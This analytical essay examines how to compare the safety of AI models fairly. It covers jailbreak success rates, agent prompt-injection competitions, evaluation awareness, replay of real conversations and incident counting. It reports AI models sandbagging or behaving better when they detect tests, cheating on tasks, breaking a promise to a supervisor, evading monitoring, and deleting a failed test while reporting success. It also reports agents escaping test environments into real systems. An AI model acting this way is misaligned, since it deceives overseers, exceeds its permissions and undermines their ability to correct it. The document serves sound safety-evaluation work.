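Chouldechova and colleagues write a threat model as M = (s, D, C). Two models that are equally safe under one threat model can differ in safety if any of the three parts changes.

The success criterion, s, determines whether an answer to a request counts as a success for the attacker. If someone asks for a phishing website, a vague outline might count under one criterion and only working code under another. A model that tends to give vague outlines will look much safer under the stricter criterion.

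D is the distribution of goals, meaning how likely an attacker is to want each thing. Suppose one model complies with 20% of requests about fraud and none of those about weapons, and another does the reverse. If requests are split equally between fraud and weapons, both models fail 10% of the time. If nine in ten requests are about fraud, the first model fails 18% of the time and the second 2%.

The conditions, C, cover the attacker's access, information, resources and number of attempts, and whether the attacker develops attacks on the target or transfers them from another model.

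The tester must also decide how to combine repeated attempts at the same goal into one result. An attack success rate usually counts goals, not attempts, so allowing more attempts per goal can only raise it. Chouldechova and colleagues require that both numbers in a comparison estimate comparable quantities, which they call "conceptual coherence". They also require both numbers to be valid measurements, and that validity depends partly on the judge.

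### Counting attempts

Let p be the chance that one attempt at a particular goal succeeds. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

With p at 1%, the chance of at least one success is 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 98% after 392. In the published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised, the attack limited to one response per goal had a 31% success rate, while the attack developed by the comparison's researchers had 89% using the best of 392. Some of that gap may reflect a better attack, but the two figures aren't enough to tell how much. A developer would create the same problem by allowing attackers one attempt against its own model and 392 against a rival's.

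Even two models with the same rate on a single attempt can be very different. Suppose model A has a 1% chance of failing each time on every prompt, while model B always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. Model C always fails on 5% of prompts. The share of prompts on which each fails at least once is:

| Attempts per prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 5% |
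| 5 | 4.9% | 1% | 5% |
| 6 | 5.9% | 1% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 5% |
| 392 | 98% | 1% | 5% |

In a test with one attempt per prompt, A and B would look equally safe, and both safer than C. From the sixth attempt on, A is the least safe of the three. An attacker who keeps trying can get almost anything out of A, whereas 99% of prompts will never work on B. But the other 1% work on the first attempt, so B could still be more dangerous than A if those prompts are about weapons.

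Repeating each prompt a few times is an easy way to tell the two patterns apart. With ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts, A would fail at least once on about 96 prompts and B on about 10.

Real models seem to fall somewhere in between. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US centre CAISI, describes repeating five hijacking tasks 25 times each against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate rose from 57% for one attempt to 80% for 25. If every attempt had had a 57% chance, at least one in 25 would almost always have succeeded, so the agent must have resisted some attacks consistently.

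The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared two attacks on the open-weight model Vicuna, using 50 requests. One attack repeatedly rewrote the request and could collect up to 25 responses, while the other used a fictional story and got one. The rewriting attack was 32 points ahead under those limits, but 50 points behind when both could collect up to five responses. The researchers also reduced the number of separate searches the rewriting attack could run, so they don't attribute the whole reversal to the response limit.

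The same study sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without a jailbreak. The automated judge found no successes after one attempt at each request, but after 100 attempts it found at least one success for half of the requests. Some of those may be false alarms, because the responses included incoherent and unrelated text, and more attempts give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 200 will report a success on about 39% of requests after 100 attempts, even if every answer is harmless.

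Developers can report both models' attack success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts and set a margin for each number of attempts, so they don't need to agree on one correct number. Two models that are 1 point apart after one attempt may be much further apart after 100.

### The bare model or the product

Filters can make one product safer than another even when the underlying models resist attacks equally well, or hide a large difference between the models. Suppose two models without filters each give harmful answers to 10% of attacks. If one company's filters stop 95% of those answers and the other's stop half, the products fail on 0.5% and 5% of attacks. If the models' rates are instead 40% and 4%, and the worse model has the better filters, both products fail on 2% of attacks, but the worse model's product depends almost entirely on its filters.

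Anyone can run published weights without the developer's filters, so the relevant comparison for misuse uses the downloaded model without removable safeguards. A result from the developer's hosted service is useful to its customers, but it shows little about what an attacker can do with a private copy.

An attacker with the weights can also remove the refusals, as CAISI noted in its GLM-5.2 assessment. A thorough comparison of two open-weight models would give testers the same time and computing budget to remove the refusals from each. If both models lose them quickly, equal refusal rates before the attack are not very reassuring, and how much each model can help an attacker matters more.

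A company hosting a model can notice hundreds of suspicious requests and close the account. Someone with a private copy of the weights can make as many attempts as their hardware allows, unmonitored, and can also choose the temperature. In experiments on Llama 2, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate for the best of 49 responses rose with temperature. In another experiment, they sent each plain request 50 times at a high temperature and succeeded on 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on the same model, though it used a different judge.

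For these reasons, allowing the same number of attempts against a hosted model and a downloaded one may be less fair than it looks. Comparing the attacker's costs is better. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each model reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A cost estimate can include accounts, computing time and failed attempts, though it depends on the testers' skill.

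The right pair of configurations depends on the claim:

| Claim | New model | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Training made the two equally resistant | Bare | Bare |
| Customers of the two services are equally protected | Hosted, usual safeguards | Hosted, usual safeguards |
| The published weights are no easier to misuse than the reference model | Weights, no removable safeguards | Whatever form attackers can get |

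If the reference model is closed, the last comparison puts an unfiltered model against a filtered one. Artificial Analysis makes this comparison in its Safety Index. Attackers do face this difference in protection, but developers of open models might reasonably object that the result gives them no credit for good safety training. Publishing the bare comparison alongside it would show how much of the gap comes from the filters. The bare comparison usually requires the closed model's developer to cooperate, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 by relaxing some filters for each other.

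### Settings to match

Once the tester has chosen the configurations, several settings can still tilt the result:

- The exact version of each model, with the dates of the test, since a developer can update a hosted model without changing its name.
- The host, if the model is available from more than one company.
- The system prompt, which is the standing instructions placed before the user's first message. A safety reminder in only one model's prompt makes that model look better trained than it is.
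- The tools available, such as a web browser or a command line, and any memory of earlier tasks.
- The reasoning effort, or how much the model works through a problem before answering.
- The temperature and the maximum length of an answer. A short limit can cut off a response before it reaches the harmful part.
- The filters on requests and answers, and any monitoring that can suspend an account.

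A model's safety may also depend on which company hosts it. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) covers 103 hosted versions of six open-weight models. On tests of tool use, reasoning and long documents, 24 of these versions scored statistically below a copy that Artificial Analysis ran itself. Hosts may compress a model to save money, limit the length of its answers or introduce bugs. The tests measured accuracy, not safety, but changes that make a model less accurate could also affect how often it refuses.

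Identical settings aren't always possible or desirable. "High" reasoning effort may mean quite different amounts of reasoning in two companies' models, and some models can't turn reasoning off. Running both models at the lowest level they share makes the test more equal but less like real use. A developer could test both models at their defaults, which most people will use, and then repeat the test at the settings that make each model least safe. If the models are close only at the defaults, the developer should say so in the claim.

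### When the model is an agent

A model's refusal rate as a chatbot is a poor guide to its safety as an agent, because the attacker may not be the user. In agent hijacking, the user's request is harmless, so the agent should complete it and ignore the instructions an outsider planted.

Gray Swan hosted a competition with a $40,000 prize pool that produced a large public comparison of agents under indirect prompt injection. Working with the UK government's AI Security Institute, CAISI and several AI developers, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*. Excluding duplicates, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Participants found at least one successful attack against every model, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

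The share of attack attempts that succeeded varied widely, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.8% for Kimi K2 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Capability didn't explain much of the variation. For example, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar scores on a hard science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often.

How much safer Opus was than Gemini depends on what counts as a successful attack and whether successes are counted by attempt or by scenario. Attacks on Gemini succeeded 17 times as often per attempt. The gap was under threefold by scenario, because participants hijacked Gemini at least once in all 37 scenarios and Opus in 13. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent also hid what it had done from the user. Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, whether or not it hid it, and the published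 figures imply about 2% for Opus, a ratio of roughly eight. A company whose agent can delete files would probably care about the harmful action even if the user found out afterwards.

The participants knew more than most real attackers would. They could see the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But they controlled only part of one outside source and couldn't adapt to the agent's behaviour within a single conversation. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks of this kind. That seems too strong, since the rates average over amateurs and experts, and a skilled attacker could do much better than average.

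The researchers tried to treat the models alike. They hid the models' names and asked developers to switch off any filters that were on by default. They turned reasoning off for most models but left it on for Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. That difference probably doesn't explain Gemini's poor result. When the researchers later replayed attacks against both versions of Kimi K2, 30% succeeded with reasoning on and 35% with it off, so reasoning seems to have made at least that model slightly more resistant.

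Three models, including DeepSeek V3.1, couldn't process images, so they weren't tested on the eight scenarios in which an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. Gemini's rate was 16.2% on those scenarios and 8.9% on scenarios with ordinary tools, so a fair comparison between Gemini and DeepSeek V3.1 would leave out the eight screen-based scenarios.

The number of attempts makes the results look more precise than they are. The paper's confidence intervals are a few tenths of a point wide, about what you would get by treating every attempt as independent. But participants chose which models and scenarios to attack and reused attacks that worked, and a few skilled people had a large influence. The researchers identified five families of reusable attacks, and in four of them every attack came from a single person. The broad ranking is more trustworthy, because it stayed fairly stable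 throughout the competition and most models had 130 to 160 attackers. I would not rely on the ranking to separate Sonnet from Haiku, at 1.0% and 1.3%.

Some of the companies involved had an interest in the outcome. Anthropic proposed the competition, advised on its design, and had the model with the lowest rate. OpenAI and Meta also had models in the test, and some of their staff co-wrote the paper. Hiding the names kept participants from favouring a company, but some scenarios could still have happened to suit one developer's training.

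Gray Swan has continued the competition with newer models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026 and describes a separate contest against production agents, meaning models inside the software that customers use. In October, the company relaunched its contest site for agents with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

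### The December 2026 tracker

At the start of December, Gray Swan drew wider attention with its Frontier Hazard Tracker. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported large differences in how leading models behave as agents, with open-weight models doing worst. The tracker is not fully independent, because Gray Swan also works with several of the developers it ranks.

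One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, with no attacker, and measures how often they cheat to complete them. Gray Swan reports cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Two agents could resist hijacking equally well and still differ greatly on this test, so a claim that they are equally safe needs evidence on both hijacking and cheating.

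For chemical weapons, the tracker puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol, a gap of less than one percentage point. But if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed about 51% of the time against Astra and 69% against Sol, a gap of 18 points. The real gap could be much smaller if each model's failures are concentrated on a few requests, as model B's were.

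The tracker also includes public contests. In one that ran from November 16 to 27, the share of attempts that broke a model ranged across 24 models from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Comparing these figures with the 0.5% to 8.5% from the earlier competition can't show whether models have become more or less safe, because the models, tasks and participants were different.

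### Fixed attacks or adapted ones

A tester can use the same fixed attacks on both models or let attackers adapt to each one. Fixed attacks take little work to run and repeat, and they allow a prompt-by-prompt comparison. But they may be less fair than they seem, because someone developed them against a particular model.

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. None of the attacks that had beaten the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tester using only the Qwen3 VL attacks would have found the two Claude models almost perfectly resistant and nearly tied, although attacks in the competition had succeeded twice as often against Sonnet as against Opus.

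The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, and at least half the time when replayed on Opus itself. On that set, Opus, the most robust model in the competition, looks no safer than many of the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro had clearly been the weakest model in the competition, but in the full replay more attacks worked on Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%) than on Gemini (45%).

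Fixed attacks also go out of date. CAISI found that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK institute then developed new attacks for that version, using some of the tasks in a simulated workplace, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest known attack. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings. The 11% was clearly a bad estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve. The newer Sonnet may still have been safer than the old one, but a fair comparison would need attacks tailored to the old version too.

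The same thing happens to defences that developers add to a model. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 of them against attackers who adapted to each one, and none held up well. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adapted attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against several agent defences that fixed attacks rarely beat. Two products with near-zero attack success rates on known attacks may therefore differ greatly in how well they resist new ones.

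Adapted attacks better indicate what a determined adversary could do, but they are harder to make equal across models. A developer's red team knows its own model best and may put more or less effort into attacking a rival's. To limit this, the same outside teams should attack both models with the same time and money, without knowing the models' names. Half the teams should start with one model and half with the other, since people learn tricks on the first that help with the second. The tester can then try every successful attack on the other model, which helps to show whether a gap comes from the models or from luck in finding attacks.

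Fixed attacks still make sense for checking that a new version hasn't become worse against known methods, provided the developer limits its claim to those methods. A claim about determined attackers needs adapted attacks, and proving equality with them takes many teams because each team's campaign counts as roughly one trial. If 20 separate teams attack each model and half succeed against each, the 90% interval for the difference extends 26 points either way. Showing non-inferiority within 5 points, with 80% power, would take about 1,240 teams per model, more than twice the number of people who entered the hijacking competition.

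## Do equal test results mean equal safety in use?

Two models with equal test scores can differ in safety once they are in use. Most users are not attacking the model, and few write prompts like a tester's. One of the models may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

Kaur says a tester needs three things before inferring how a model will behave in use from how it behaves in a test: enough trials, prompts that represent real use, and good behaviour that extends beyond the prompts tested. A bigger benchmark helps only with the number of trials.

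### Test prompts and real requests

Safety benchmarks concentrate on difficult prompts because ordinary ones rarely draw an unsafe answer. But ordinary requests are so much more common that rare failures on them can add up to more unsafe answers in total. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of difficult prompts, so they tie on a benchmark of such prompts. If one real request in 1,000 is difficult, each model gives 100 unsafe answers to difficult prompts per million requests. If the first model also fails on one ordinary request in 100,000 and the second on one in 5,000, their totals are about 110 and 300 unsafe answers per million requests.

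Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested how well such a benchmark predicts changes in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares real ChatGPT traffic across several GPT-5 releases with scores on a benchmark of prompts that had drawn bad answers from earlier models. In 13 cases, a type of forbidden content became more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The benchmark predicted the direction of the change in seven of them, about as often as a coin toss would. With only 13 cases, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 25% to 81%. Still, OpenAI's statements that successive models perform "comparably" depend on a benchmark of this general kind.

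### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy overview by O'Brien, describes two ways this can make a model look less dangerous. The model may hide its abilities on a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging, or it may act more safely than usual. Either could lead to a false claim of equal safety, because developers also cite low capability as a reason to think a model adds no risk.

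Evidence that models can recognise when they are being tested has built up quickly. Hobbhahn (2025), who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that signs of this awareness had risen from 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models. He also described experiments in which removing the awareness increased covert misbehaviour and adding it reduced it. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, named Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among them.

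OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) discusses evaluation awareness and whether test results hold outside the test. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), the company says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators expect.

The trend is not perfectly steady. Forkast, a news site, reported that Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned in 16% of samples that it might be in an alignment test, compared with 43% for an earlier GPT-5.5 checkpoint. The newer model may have detected fewer tests, or it may only have mentioned them less often.

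Most tests are easy to spot. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. But a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, and a model can notice a test without behaving differently.

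### Equal scores, unequal awareness

Two models can get equal test results but differ in safety in use if one of them can tell when it is being tested. In a hypothetical example, model A behaves the same way everywhere and gives unsafe answers to 2% of prompts. Model B recognises 80% of test prompts and answers all of those safely, but it gives unsafe answers to 10% of the prompts it takes to be real. It also mistakes 5% of real requests for tests and answers those safely. Both models therefore give unsafe answers to 2% of test prompts, but in real use the rate is 2% for A and 9.5% for B.

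| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to 1,000 test prompts | 20 | 20 (none of the 800 it recognises, 20 of the other 200) |
| Unsafe answers to 1,000 real requests | 20 | 95 (none of the 50 it mistakes for tests, 95 of the other 950) |

The models get the same test score, but B is nearly five times as unsafe in use. If B recognised 99% of the test prompts, we could learn almost nothing from its score about how it behaves on the rest. Out of 1,000 prompts, B could fail all ten that it didn't recognise and still match A, as long as it failed only ten of the 990 that it did.

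*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment in which two Claude models reacted differently to being told they were in a test. peralice put both models in an environment that tempts agents to cheat and, in half of the comparison, began the prompt with a line saying that the environment was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". Without the line, Fable 5.1 cheated 57% of the time and Fable 5.2 34%. With it, the rates were 53% and 7%. Fable 5.1 therefore cheated less than twice as often as Fable 5.2 without the line, but more than seven times as often with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days, mostly in one environment, and calls it very tentative.

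Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared agents' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, such as how to respond to a warning or restriction. All six models did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in real use.

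In a follow-up experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose moved its score substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was true and in the other if it was false. This may explain why peralice's line, which announced a test and hinted at what the test measured, had such an effect on Fable 5.2.

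A study by Apollo Research and OpenAI also suggests that a model's beliefs about how it is scored can greatly affect its behavior. *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, describes how the researchers trained copies of a model on documents that gave them opposite beliefs about what the grader rewarded. Each copy promised a supervisor not to edit a file, then faced a task that required editing it. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

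A tester who wants to claim that two models are equally safe can't assume that their true unsafe-response rates are a little higher than the measured ones, because the error may go in either direction and may differ between the models. For example, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's latest release, GPT-6.2 Astra, performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but showed more signs of evaluation awareness and was better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought in some tests. The similar scores alone can't establish whether the two models behave similarly or the newer one behaves worse when it doesn't suspect a test.

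Developers could report evaluation awareness as a separate result, as an earlier study by Needham and colleagues proposed, according to The Decoder. Anthropic partly does so. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites the company's finding that awareness influenced a substantive choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic drew on the model's written reasoning and on its internal activity, which can reveal awareness that the written reasoning leaves out. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A comparison between models needs that estimate, and a tester can get it by running both models on the same tasks with and without clues that reveal the test, then reporting how far each model's score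 moves.

### Replaying real conversations

Another solution is to test the models on real conversations. Williams and colleagues take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply. A program searches the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and a judge counts the familiar kinds. The resulting rates are forecasts, which OpenAI can check after release by applying the same judge to real traffic.

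GPT-5.2 labelled similar shares of replayed and real conversations as tests (5.1% and 5.4%). Its chain of thought referred to an alignment test in 0.007% of replayed conversations and 0.018% of real ones, compared with 26.8% of tests designed to provoke scheming.

The main test of the replay method was the release of GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated their software after the release. Replay predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for the benchmark of difficult prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases studied, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might have been forecast as 15 or about 7.

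"Calculator hacking" is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator but presents this to the user as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product.

Replay also failed to beat a simple forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Replay came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it was no better on the overall measure the researchers had chosen in advance. The simple forecast amounts to claiming that the new model is exactly as safe as its predecessor. It did well partly because nine of the 20 rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5. Replay came closer for eight of the 11 rates that changed more, so it is mainly useful for finding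 where the new model's safety differs from its predecessor's.

The median forecast error is a factor of 1.5, so about half the forecasts would fall outside a margin of that size. A developer claiming equal safety would do better to replay the same conversations with both models and compare the results. Errors that affect both models equally would then cancel out. But if, for example, the replay software handles the browser badly and the new model uses the browser much more often, the errors won't cancel.

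The results for GPT-5.4 cover only part of its use. The researchers left out business accounts, the API, the coding product Codex and conversations with attached files, and they replayed only one reply per conversation. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, so red teaming is still necessary for the rarest and most serious harms.

Agents are harder to replay, because a new model may run commands that the old one never ran, and running them on live systems could cause the harm being studied. OpenAI replayed 120,000 of its own employees' coding sessions by having another language model simulate the tools' responses, using the original session and a copy of the code. A program that tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones did no better than chance. In these replays, which OpenAI ran before release, GPT-5.5 behaved worse than GPT-5.4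 in most categories.

### Comparing rivals on public conversations

A developer can replay its own customers' conversations, but outsiders can't, and a rival has different customers. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence is often available only to the company that built the model. When people download a model's weights, as they can with DeepSeek's R1, even the developer can't see most of how they use it.

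WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who agreed to share them, is a partial substitute for private data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of its conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. The resulting predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in real use about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for spotting large differences but far too weak to establish that two models are equally safe. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024. They also came from ChatGPT users, so they may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than a rival's.

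### User reports and rates

Users can flag bad answers, which helps developers discover failures they hadn't thought to test for. But flags are a poor way to estimate how often failures happen. Someone who is insulted may well report it, but someone who asked for a phishing email and got one has no reason to. The number of flags also depends on how easy the button is to find. A developer can use flags to learn what to look for, then search for it in a random sample of all conversations, flagged or not.

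Any resulting rate needs a clearly stated unit. The calculator-hacking rate of 35.2 per 100,000 replies is 352 per million replies. If conversations average five replies and each failure occurs in a different conversation, it is also about 1,760 per million conversations. A company that reported its own model's rate per reply and a rival's per conversation would make the rival's model look five times worse even if both models failed equally often. At rates this low, people also need to check every reply that the judge flags, because a false alarm on one in 10,000 harmless replies adds about 100 cases per million replies.

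People also use different models for different things. Suppose two models each cause five harmful events per million ordinary chats and 100 per million agent tasks. If agent tasks make up 10% of the first model's use and half of the second's, the overall rates are 14.5 and 52.5 per million. The second model looks more than three times as dangerous, although the two are equally safe at each kind of task. Comparing rates for each kind of task, or applying the same mix of tasks to both models, avoids this error.

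A developer comparing two of its own models can do better by randomly assigning users to one or the other during the same weeks. Using the same weeks matters because rates drift. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate varied more during one model's time in service than between successive models, though OpenAI was also changing system prompts during those periods. A developer that compared the new model's first month with the old model's last could mistake that drift for a change in safety.

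### Why incident counts can't rank models

In 2026, several companies disclosed that their agents had got out of control during testing. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, wrote in August that this had happened at three or more AI companies and had affected outside businesses that had never agreed to take part. OpenAI disclosed in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to get a higher score. According to 钛媒体, the model carried out more than 17,000 operations there, and nobody noticed while it was happening.

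Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its September assessment, testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Here, believing they were in a test made the models more dangerous, because they discounted signs that the systems were real.

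A company with fewer reported incidents isn't necessarily safer, because the count depends on what is treated as one incident. The Hugging Face break-in could be counted as one incident or as 17,000 unauthorised operations. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September, and Tech Times UK's *AI Model Claims It Doesn't Answer to Humans and Must Be 'Freed'* (2026) lists hidden errors, invented information and unauthorised use of tools among them. Adding those six to OpenAI's total and comparing it with Anthropic's four break-ins would mix very different events.

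A rate also needs a denominator, meaning the number of occasions on which an incident could have happened. These break-ins happened in tests that gave agents hacking tasks, so ordinary ChatGPT or Claude conversations would be the wrong denominator. Even the total number of hacking tests could mislead. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company ran 40,000 cybersecurity tests, but a misconfiguration gave agents real internet access in only 50. Four break-ins would be 0.01% of all the tests, but 8% of those in which a break-in was possible. A good denominator for outside break-ins would be the number of runs, or hours of running time, in which an agent had a hacking task and a working connection to outside systems. There would also be separate figures for different permissions, because an agent that can only read files can't delete them.

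The public count also depends on how many incidents a company notices and how many of those it discloses. Suppose two companies each run a million comparable tasks and each have 20 break-ins. The first notices 80% of them and discloses all of those, so the public hears of 16. The second notices 25% and discloses 40% of those, so the public hears of two, and the first company looks eight times as dangerous even though both had the same number of break-ins.

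Even with perfect reporting, a difference in incident counts could be due to chance. If one company had four incidents and another had six in the same number of comparable runs, the 95% intervals for their expected counts would be about 1 to 10 and 2 to 13.

Outside researchers have shown that the rate of more common failures can be measured properly. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the research organisation Transluce. An agent seriously misrepresented its success in around 2% of them and evaded monitoring in around 2%. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported that the conversion was complete. Both rates are shares of all the sessions examined, and Zhang applied the same definitions to every session, whether or not the user had complained.

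### What a fair comparison in use would need

Two developers comparing their models in use would first have to agree on what counts as an incident, how severe it has to be, and whether a long chain of harmful actions counts once or many times. They would also need to publish how much each model is used for the same kinds of task with the same permissions, and apply the same judge to random samples from both services. Since each company can measure only its own traffic, an outside auditor could give both the same judge and a hidden set of conversations, some containing known violations, to check how many each company's monitoring catches.

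The users would have to be similar too. Few AI companies will randomly assign customers to a competitor's product, but some large customers already use several models. One of these customers could randomly divide comparable tasks between two models, with the same tools and permissions, and give the auditor the records. The result would apply to that business and others like it, and may help them choose between the models.

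Monitoring has to continue after release, because users find new uses for a model and developers keep changing the product around it. A finding that two models had similar rates in their first month should include a date, and the developer should repeat the comparison after any major change to either model's tools, filters or system prompt. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, includes plans to monitor models after release and disclose incidents. For open-weight models, monitoring can cover only the services whose hosts agree to take part.

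OpenAI has also begun to let outsiders see more of the evidence. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will work at the company and examine how well its internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research will have six people there for four months, and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says their work will cover training, tests and the use of models inside OpenAI. Both groups plan to publish the conditions they worked under. Their findings could show whether OpenAI's tests reliably measure how its own models behave, but a comparison with a rival's models would require the rival to give evaluators access on similar terms.

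## Does matching a model already on the market make a release acceptable?

A new model might be as safe as a rival already in use and still be too dangerous to release, because the rival might be too dangerous as well. Developers and regulators still often count a match with an existing model in favour of a release. The most detailed official rule of this kind is in the EU's Code of Practice, which lets a developer skip certain checks on a "similarly safe or safer" model.

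### The EU's conditions

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out the rule in their chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. The chapter is for developers of the most advanced models. The EU's AI Act presumes that these models carry "systemic risk" if their training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act is binding, and the European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2, 2026.

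A developer claims the status for one risk at a time, so the same model could count as similarly safe on biological weapons but not on hacking. Each claim compares one version of the new model with one version of a "safe reference model", which has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or its developer has put it through the Code's full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.
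- The developer making the comparison knows enough about it, including its design, abilities, tendencies and safety measures.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The first condition allows older models that never went through the Code's assessment to serve as references. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 were both released early enough to meet it, so only the third condition could exclude them on safety grounds. This matters less as time passes, because the new model must not be noticeably more capable than its reference, and the strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than any from mid-2025.

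The new model has its own three conditions to meet:

- After working through what could go wrong, the developer doesn't foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
- On relevant "light-weight benchmarks", the new model's scores are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error".
- The developer knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is higher.

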